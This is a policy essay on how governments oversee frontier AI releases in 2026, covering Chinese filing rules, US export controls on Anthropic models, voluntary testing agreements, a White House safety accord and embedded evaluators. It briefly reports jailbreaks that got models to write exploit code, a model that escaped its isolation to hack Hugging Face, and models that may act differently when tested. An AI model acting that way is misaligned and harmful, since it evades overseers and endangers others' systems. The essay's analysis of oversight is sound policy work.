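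Some AI models are easier to withdraw than drugs. Pills may already be in people's homes when a regulator recalls them, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone at once. But if the company has published the model's weights, anyone may have a copy and nobody can recall them all. Approval before release matters most for these models and for harms that happen too fast for a regulator to react.

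The Commission also enforces EU competition law, which gives it one advantage as a convener that the FDA lacked. If it invited developers to compare safety tests, they would have some reason to think it would not prosecute them for doing so, though national competition authorities and private claimants could still bring cases.

### China's filing rules

China comes closest to approving AI services before release. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, such services include general chatbots.

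The process is called filing rather than licensing in the rules, but it works much like an approval. The company assesses its own service and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office. Officials review them, may ask for changes, and pass the application to the national office, which publishes a list of services that have completed the process. The list had 302 entries by the end of 2024. Baidu, a Chinese search company, had offered its chatbot Ernie Bot only to selected users since March 2023, and opened it to everyone on 31 August, two weeks after the rules took effect.

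A 2024 document from the national committee on cybersecurity standards sets out what the assessment should include. It lists 31 risks, from content that threatens the political system to discrimination and copyright infringement. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a list of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a list it should answer.

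Officials can also inspect a service after launch, and the company must explain its training data and algorithms during the inspection. If the company refuses to correct a violation, officials can order it to suspend the service.

These are stronger controls on release than the American, British or European institutes have, but they cover only services offered to the public in China. A company can develop a model, use it internally or sell it abroad without filing under the measures. The required tests mostly concern what a chatbot says, so officials learn much less from a pass about whether an agent might hack another company's computers.

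The CAC, which is also a Communist Party office, holds these powers. China's nearest equivalent to the foreign institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and research institutes that started work in 2025. It can represent Chinese researchers abroad and support joint studies, but it has no power over companies' releases.

### Where the claim is true and where it is false

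The US and UK institutes and the Chinese association have no binding authority over AI companies. The EU AI Office does, since it can fine companies that don't answer its questions and ask the Commission to take a model off the market. But no institute, including the AI Office, has the FDA's power to keep a product off the market until it is approved. China's CAC has a similar power over public chatbots, but the institutes' researchers do not control that regulator.

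The EU's power also stops at its borders. A developer that objects to the AI Office's demands can withhold a model from Europe and release it elsewhere. In 2024, Meta said it would withhold a Llama model that could process images from Europe because regulation there was too unpredictable. Drug companies could hardly avoid the FDA by staying out of the United States, which is the world's largest market for medicines. The AI Office's influence over American developers therefore depends on how much revenue they would give up by staying out of Europe.

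## Did the US government act as a gatekeeper for AI models in 2026?

For a few weeks it did, in effect. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline, and White House offices got OpenAI to launch its next model only to customers the administration had approved. The US institute cannot give companies orders, but other parts of the government sometimes can. However, the officials published no criteria for these decisions, so developers could not know whether sharing safety tests with rivals would help them release a model.

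### From the FDA comparison to a voluntary order

The administration's change of mind about AI oversight began with Mythos, a model that Anthropic previewed in April. Mythos could quickly find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software, some of them decades old, and Anthropic gave access to only a few partner companies. Kevin Hassett was discussing the response to Mythos on 6 May when he made his comparison with FDA drug approval, according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026). Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026) says that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played down the remark inside the administration.

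Officials then drafted an order that was much less demanding for companies than Hassett's comparison implied. Under the draft, developers could volunteer their most capable models for government examination up to 90 days before launch. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony that day, telling reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and David Sacks had each spoken to him in the hours before, according to Washington Post reporting that Görgen cites.

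Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June, with Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) noting that the window had shrunk from 90 days to 30. The text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the following process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cybersecurity.
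2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The same section rules out any reading that would create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though press reports often described a 30-day review before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the trusted-partner stage can last, so a model might never reach the public.

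### The directive to Anthropic

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a mandatory restriction. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the version of the technology it had just released to the public, without an export licence. The ban applied wherever the person lived and included Anthropic's own employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

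Commerce normally uses export controls to keep goods such as advanced computer chips out of foreign hands. It can require a single company to get a licence by sending it a private "is informed" letter, without first consulting the public on a rule. Lutnick cited two grounds in his letter, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

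The quarrel was over a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had used one to make Fable 5 find software weaknesses and write code showing how to attack them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

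Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed only minor weaknesses, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The government may have had better evidence than it disclosed, but Anthropic says officials described the problem to it only verbally.

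Commerce lifted its controls in two steps. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, so the more powerful model returned before Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June after a departmental review. Anthropic restored access the next day, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

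### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI never received an export-control letter, but it changed its plans after the White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser asked it to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of partners. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that Sam Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer", and describes the request as the government's first to an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

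AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol began on 26 June with about 20 customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* objected to making such a process "the long-term default". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

CNBC reported on 17 July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that administration officials were also now choosing the early users of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Until then Anthropic had picked the companies that could use Mythos, and OpenAI had run a similar programme. The White House replied that participation was voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Earlier that month Sriram Krishnan, its outgoing AI adviser, had said the administration would not require formal licensing (PYMNTS, 2026, *White House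 Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*).

The order had given officials until 1 August to design the permanent framework. On 4 August they met technology companies at the White House, and the details that emerged included an exemption for lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The administration finalised the framework that month but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

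The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, lists what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether a developer that joins may still share its models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would hurt the UK AI Security Institute, which helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treated the models that came after GPT-5.6 the same way.

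### How the restrictions compare with FDA approval

| | FDA drug approval | US restrictions on AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory authority | Congress requires approval before sale | Disputed for the Anthropic letter, none cited for the OpenAI request or the voluntary framework |
| Published criteria | Benefits must outweigh known risks for the intended patients | None |
| Standard of evidence | Normally two well-designed clinical trials | None stated |
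| Appeal | A company can challenge the decision in court | None offered in Lutnick's letters |
| Who decides | A civilian health agency | The commerce secretary, White House offices and the NSA's director |

The government's main legal difficulty is that Anthropic's customers send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back, but never receive the model itself. Commerce's own export-control bureau said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

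Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that giving a foreign laboratory access to a model might amount to handing over the technology, because the laboratory can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. But export rules exclude a program's compiled version from this kind of control, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

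Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the government's authority at least plausible because some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, could count as controlled technology. That argument supports restricting dangerous answers more than it supports banning all foreign use. The regulation on military intelligence also doesn't fit the letter well, since the letter covered every foreign national, not only those connected with a few countries.

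*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, argues that even the administration did not seem to know what a company must do to release a model as capable as Mythos. A drug company, by contrast, can read the FDA's published rules before it starts its trials.

Anthropic says that before Fable's launch, the US government, the British institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards, and that none found a method that worked broadly. The government then acted on a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, because none can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak.

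It is only partly clear what satisfied officials in the end. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and the US institute tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is evidence of what satisfied officials, but it covers only one company's response to one objection.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's export rules include a procedure for appealing administrative actions. But Anthropic's models were offline from the evening the letter arrived, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge agencies in court. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the court may not decide the question.

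Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments would have had a say in an ordinary licence application. The Pentagon had already branded Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the export controls. Both fed a suspicion that the government was punishing the company. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that if the restrictions were necessary, the government should have applied them to other laboratories' models too.

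### Was it licensing in all but name?

Adam Conner makes the fullest case that the government acted as a gatekeeper, in a Lawfare article and in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where he works. He argues that the administration now sets the standards a model must meet, chooses who may use it early and decides when the public can have it, though he concedes that no single step created a licensing system. Lee (2026) reached a similar conclusion in June in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, because the request to OpenAI suggested that Anthropic had not been a special case.

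Kessler gave some of the best evidence for this view. When a congressman asked him how the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Export-control violations carry criminal penalties, so a developer that has seen a rival lose two products in an evening has good reason to agree to a request.

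The administration's defenders, including Sacks, point to the order itself, which he emphasised forbids a new licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral briefing for Congress, also describes the order as stopping short of licensing, and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. Just Security's essay adds that the courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system with no statute behind it. In June, the government reportedly had no plans to put export controls on other models with similar abilities.

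The case for calling the government's role licensing is stronger for June and July than for the months since. The letter to Anthropic comes close to gatekeeping, since the company could not resume normal sales until Lutnick was satisfied, although a developer able to verify its customers' nationality could have kept selling to Americans. The request to OpenAI had no legal force, and worked because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic. Since August, the framework's secrecy has made the question hard to settle. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the early summer better than the term "licensing" does, as a set of interventions in particular companies without clear rules.

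Some critics of the episode don't object to gatekeeping itself. In its statement, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided the law set out a fair and transparent process. Members of Congress have proposed bills along these lines.

### Did the government reward shared safety evidence?

An unpredictable gatekeeper can make official approval very valuable without giving companies a reason to work together. At the invented figure of $20 million a week used earlier, 18 days offline would cost a developer about $51 million, so V, the value of acceptance in the joining condition, is large. Suppose the developer thinks a shared safety test would cut the chance of such a shutdown by only five percentage points, because officials have not said whether they would consider the results. The test is then worth about $2.6 million to the developer, less than the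 $10 million cost of joining. If better relations with officials would cut the chance by 40 points, they are worth about $21 million, and the developer should spend its money on them instead.

Companies seem to have valued access to officials. Just Security's essay argues that a partnership with the White House benefits large developers by helping them keep out competitors. It cites a law firm, A&O Shearman, that urged companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that membership may be among the most sought-after in corporate America. Anthropic increased its lobbying spending from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million a year later, according to Görgen, but this was before the June order, so the gate cannot have caused the increase.

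But the shutdown also led to some joint safety work. As part of the settlement, Anthropic announced that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to score the severity of jailbreaks, modelled on the system that security specialists use to rate software flaws. A common score addresses the cause of the June dispute, which was that the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to decide whether the jailbreak was minor or grave. The project is fairly similar to the drug companies' joint work on kidney tests.

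Unlike the FDA, Commerce has not publicly promised to use the results, and its agreement with Anthropic covers only Anthropic. The companies may still find the scores useful among themselves, for example to decide which jailbreaks to fix first.

The June order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which AI companies and infrastructure operators are meant to work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The Treasury has this convening role even though it has no power to approve AI models. However, the clearinghouse deals with flaws in ordinary software, so a developer can take part without telling its rivals how it tests its own models or makes them safe.

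The affair may have made companies more reluctant to share. Amazon's researchers found a weakness in a partner's product, the finding reached the government, and the product was off the market for 18 days. Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call from Amazon and said the government made its own evaluation. Still, a developer that lets another company test its model now has to consider that the results could lead to an export-control letter. Commerce has not publicly offered AI developers anything like the protection that American aviation regulators gave pilots who reported honest mistakes.

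### Why the US institute may not benefit

The US institute came close to having influence without gatekeeping power, because its tests counted in someone else's decision. When members of Congress pressed Kessler on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the institute, which is in the same department. The institute gave its verdict on Anthropic's improved safeguards just before Lutnick lifted the controls. If developers believed a good result from the institute would protect them from Commerce, they would have a reason to help it design better tests.

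Several things weaken that belief. The June order has the NSA decide which models need special treatment, while NIST, the institute's parent agency, is one of several bodies that the lead agencies must consult. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that, days after Trump signed the order, officials told the institute to stop publishing its evaluations. Other officials had reportedly been pushing for the traditional national security agencies to take charge of such work.

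Classification makes convening harder because companies can improve a test together only if they know what it measures and how well they have to do. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn its own result but not be free to discuss it with others. Some secrecy is justified, though, because a detailed test of hacking ability could help hackers.

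The gatekeeping under the order also covers fewer risks than the institute studies. It is meant to catch models with dangerous cyber abilities, and the Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from broader AI safety towards security. Nothing in the order would let developers release a model sooner because they had pooled their methods for checking whether models deceive users.

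Power that depends on particular officials is also a poor basis for long projects. The companies in the kidney consortium knew that the FDA would still be judging their drugs in ten years. AI developers have no such assurance about the commerce secretary or the national cyber director, and they have already seen one order withdrawn on the day of its signing. They therefore have reason to win over whoever is in charge now.

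The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes to make the system less dependent on officials' judgement. It objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside expert to catch errors. Under the proposal, independent research centres that already work for the Defense Department would assess the tests, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The extra review would take time and money, but the think tank considers this manageable because the centres already have the contracts and secure buildings. NIST would gain a public role in deciding who gets early access, but developers would still need a commitment that officials would count jointly built tests when deciding on a release.

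## What do voluntary testing agreements get from AI companies?

Voluntary testing agreements give governments early access to frontier models, and companies sometimes fix the weaknesses that testers find. The agreements have not led rival developers to share their safety methods, because each company deals with the testers separately. Companies sign mainly because the agreements require little of them and leave them free to release a model whatever the testers conclude.

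### How a testing agreement works

The US institute announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to its major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST said the institute had by then renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but did not set out the new terms.

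A test usually goes like this:

1. The developer gives the testers access to a model before release. They may get early versions as well as the one the company plans to launch. OpenAI gave outside assessors both kinds for its o3 model, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a nonprofit's questionnaire for AI companies.
2. The testers measure what the model can do, often with its safeguards weakened or removed. A model that refuses to plan a cyberattack may be incapable of it or may only be declining, and testers cannot easily tell which while the safeguards are on.
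3. They may also test the safeguards themselves, by trying to get round them.
4. They tell the company what they found. In the United States, evaluators from several agencies can take part and some of the work can happen in classified settings, where officials can presumably try problems that they could not show to a company.
5. The company decides what to change and when to release the model.

The UK AI Security Institute works in much the same way. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, it gave the model a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.5 could complete the attack, and the institute judged the model the most capable in the world at individual hacking tasks, according to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

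The company and the government see the test results. The public and rival developers see only what the institute publishes and what the company includes in its system card, the safety document that developers publish with a new model. The American institute now publishes very little.

A company breaks no law by refusing to hand over a model or ignoring a finding. Since June 2026, however, American developers have had to consider how the Commerce Department might react.

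### What companies have changed after a test

NIST has not listed the changes that companies made after the US institute's evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell how often a test leads to a change.

In one published case, OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US institute had found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that operates a computer on the user's behalf. A skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the systems the agent could reach. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. A company wants to fix such flaws as much as the testers do, and the repair did not delay a product.

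The British tests of GPT-5.5 had a more mixed result. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, after six hours. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem. It also said other outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. But OpenAI released the model to the public even though the institute had not been able to check the final version.

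The test led OpenAI to change its safeguards but did not make it wait for the institute to confirm that the change had worked. Transformer concedes that the new safeguards may be sound, and that OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts. But it objects that the public has only the company's word that the safeguards work. The kidney consortium, by contrast, had to answer the FDA's questions before it got a decision.

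The public might never learn that a company had flatly rejected a finding. Either the institute or the company would have to disclose it, and neither has much to gain from doing so. The company would embarrass itself, and the institute needs the company's consent for the next test.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it. Microsoft had signed a testing agreement with the US institute four months earlier, so its decision not to sign the accord does not mean it refuses outside testing of its models.

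Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did much to bring his rivals together. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that Zuckerberg had the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. He circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped him gather support. Competitors can evidently agree on a text within days without a regulator when the president is the host, but these companies agreed mostly on things that each would do alone.

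*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the four commitments. The accord contained no dates, and the companies settled those with the White House task force on 3 December. The table combines the commitments with the deadlines Stan lists.

| Commitment | What it involves | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use; keeping them from hacking into or accessing systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan and timetable by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
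| Internal team | Checking that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assessing independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Receiving reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and making sure that the company acts on them | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

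A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he saw "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signers accepted that turning the four steps into law might eventually make sense.

Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. But existing controls sometimes fail, which is an argument for having somebody check them. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet.

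The auditor has a narrower job than an FDA reviewer, who compares every company's drug with the same legal requirement. Each AI company writes its own minimum standards, and the auditor assesses whether the resulting controls work. An auditor could therefore approve a company whose controls work as the company intended, even if a rival's auditor would have expected more.

Trump also said the companies were "really gonna be policing each other", according to IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026). None of the four commitments gives a company the right to inspect a rival. The signers separately agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which is the closest the accord comes to the PSTC's work. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, describes the December meeting as covering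 implementation, dates and cryptography, and does not mention shared safety tests.

The US institute does not appear to have played a leading part. Stan names four officials who attended in December, and none of them runs the institute. One was Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, whom three of the institute's officials were reportedly due to join.

### Evaluators inside the companies

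Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a test just before release comes too late for some risks. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing one, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Some risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models, which nobody can learn from the model alone. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo proposes placing outside evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its argument about timing is hard to dispute.

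Anthropic moved first, and in October 2026 it began giving six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they got company equipment and desks. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them, though it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants the public to be able to hold it to account but cannot publish everything. The evaluators see the unpublished information on the public's behalf, because some of it would help criminals and some, such as how Anthropic trains its models, is commercially valuable.

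METR's first reports under the arrangement show that it can produce open disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger of AI systems speeding up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

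According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, telling METR that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the redactions and describe their importance, so readers know how much they are missing, but rivals cannot learn from the evidence.

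OpenAI followed in November with agreements for METR and three other organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. The terms vary:

- Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them, from training through to use inside the company (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
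- Transluce, a research nonprofit, will spend six weeks on site checking whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
- Goodfire, the fourth organisation, is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

These evaluators work within an agreed scope. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily brought in credible partners, but noted that the company presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

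Embedded evaluators seem to learn more than a government laboratory does from a finished model, because they can see how a company trains, tests and monitors its systems. But they depend on the company just as much, since it decides who gets access and on what terms. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits of its access, which is a useful protection if Apollo's scope turns out to be too narrow to answer its questions.

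### Why companies sign, and what would make them stop

A company has little reason to sign for the sake of official acceptance (Δp × V in the joining condition), because no official decision formally depends on passing the institute's tests. It signs for the direct benefits of taking part (M).

Some of those benefits are practical. Expert testers find flaws that the company missed, and US government testers can draw on knowledge that private testers lack. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early models since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*, so it had taken on some of the burden of testing before it signed anything with a government. British testers got access to GPT-5.5 although the UK institute has no power over an American company, so good testing evidently has some value to the developer.

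Other benefits are political. Zuckerberg said the accord was meant to give the public and customers "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend". The companies had reason to worry about public confidence. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that in a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of respondents feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent said it would be good to slow development. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

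Companies may also sign to head off something stricter. The US institute announced its three new agreements on 5 May, one day after the first reports that the administration was considering government tests before release. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* mentions both. The companies must have been negotiating for longer than a day, so the timing is weak evidence of this motive, but they may have seen the proposal coming. Executive Order 14409 then made the review voluntary.

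Voluntary testing agreements cost AI companies little. The testers do not compete with the company or pass its secrets to rivals, so the expected loss from disclosure is small, and an agreement with a government laboratory carries almost no antitrust risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement brings a company $4 million in benefits, costs $2 million in staff time, and carries an expected disclosure loss of $500,000. The company would gain $1.5 million by signing.

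Small changes in the terms could reverse that. If the company had to hold back a release for even one week until the testers were satisfied, it would lose $20 million, using the invented figure from earlier, which is far more than the agreement was worth. Companies sign these agreements in large part because they are free to ignore the results, but that freedom also makes the agreements weak as a safety measure.

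How officials use test results also matters. If a company thought giving the institute more information would make a shutdown like Anthropic's even five percentage points more likely, the expected cost would be about $2.6 million on the earlier figures, more than the $1.5 million gain. Leaks of results to a competitor would have a similar effect.

However, a developer that left now might make officials suspicious, and officials have shown that they can act quickly. The threat of export controls could therefore make companies both more nervous about what the institute finds and more afraid to leave. A company might then keep its agreement but give testers less time or an older version of the model. The institute would still list the company as a partner and count the agreement as a success.

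### Do separate agreements lead rivals to share?

Voluntary testing agreements have produced nothing comparable to the PSTC so far. A developer that signs with the US or British institute learns about its own model. The institute sees several companies' models and may improve its tests from one to the next, but the agreements give the companies no way to compare findings with each other.

A company willing to sign a testing agreement may be unwilling to join a consortium. The company in the example gets $4 million in benefits from the agreement. If showing its methods to competitors raised its total costs to $10 million, the figure used for the drug company, it would need at least $6 million in extra benefits to take part. Signed testing agreements are therefore weak evidence that developers would share their methods with one another.

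METR, a nonprofit, has come closest to pooling rivals' information. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a confidential report for each developer, then published a single report that drew on all of them after the developers approved what it could disclose. It plans to repeat the exercise periodically.

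Like C-Path, METR is a nonprofit outside the industry that collected data the companies would not give one another. But C-Path's members compared their tests so that the FDA could accept the best ones, whereas METR used its own evaluations to judge the overall risk. The developers supplied models and information but did not have to agree on a common test, and no authority had promised to rely on the result.

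The scientific case for pooling tests is good. After OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic said that such work goes better when organisations share their findings, because "no single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone" (VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*). Anthropic's redactions a year later may be consistent with this, because it was protecting information that could speed up its rivals' research. A method of testing whether a model deceives its users may reveal much less of that information.

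AI developers could try out one another's safety tests only on models already on sale, which would protect their secrets much as using known toxic substances did for the kidney consortium. The US institute would be a natural host. When the institute announced the May agreements, Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, praised it as the right place in government for "convening AI companies and stakeholders on a voluntary basis". But it would still have to give companies a reason to share their best tests with competitors.

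## Can government purchasing give companies a reason to cooperate?

Government purchasing could give AI developers a reason to share safety tests if agencies bought only models that had passed a test the developers built together. Under the main federal purchasing rules, agencies instead ask each vendor for its own documents, and the rules are mostly about accuracy and political bias.

A government agency gets leverage when it can refuse to buy a model unless the developer supplies a document, passes a test or lets in an auditor. If the contract includes the same condition, the agency can stop paying or cancel when the developer fails to meet it. Because the government is acting as a customer, it does not need a law regulating AI developers. But a developer that refuses loses only the government's business, whereas a drug company that cannot satisfy the FDA cannot sell its drug anywhere in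 the United States.

If agencies required a test that the US institute had checked, the institute would gain influence without buying anything.

### What federal agencies ask of AI vendors

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to carry out the order. They must write two principles into their contracts for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers.

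Agencies must request four things from every vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which usually summarises the training process, known risks and test scores
- guides that help users get good results
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more information can ask what the safety filters block, how the developer tested for bias and what the tests found. It should make the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that it can cancel the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a problem. The budget office advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights.

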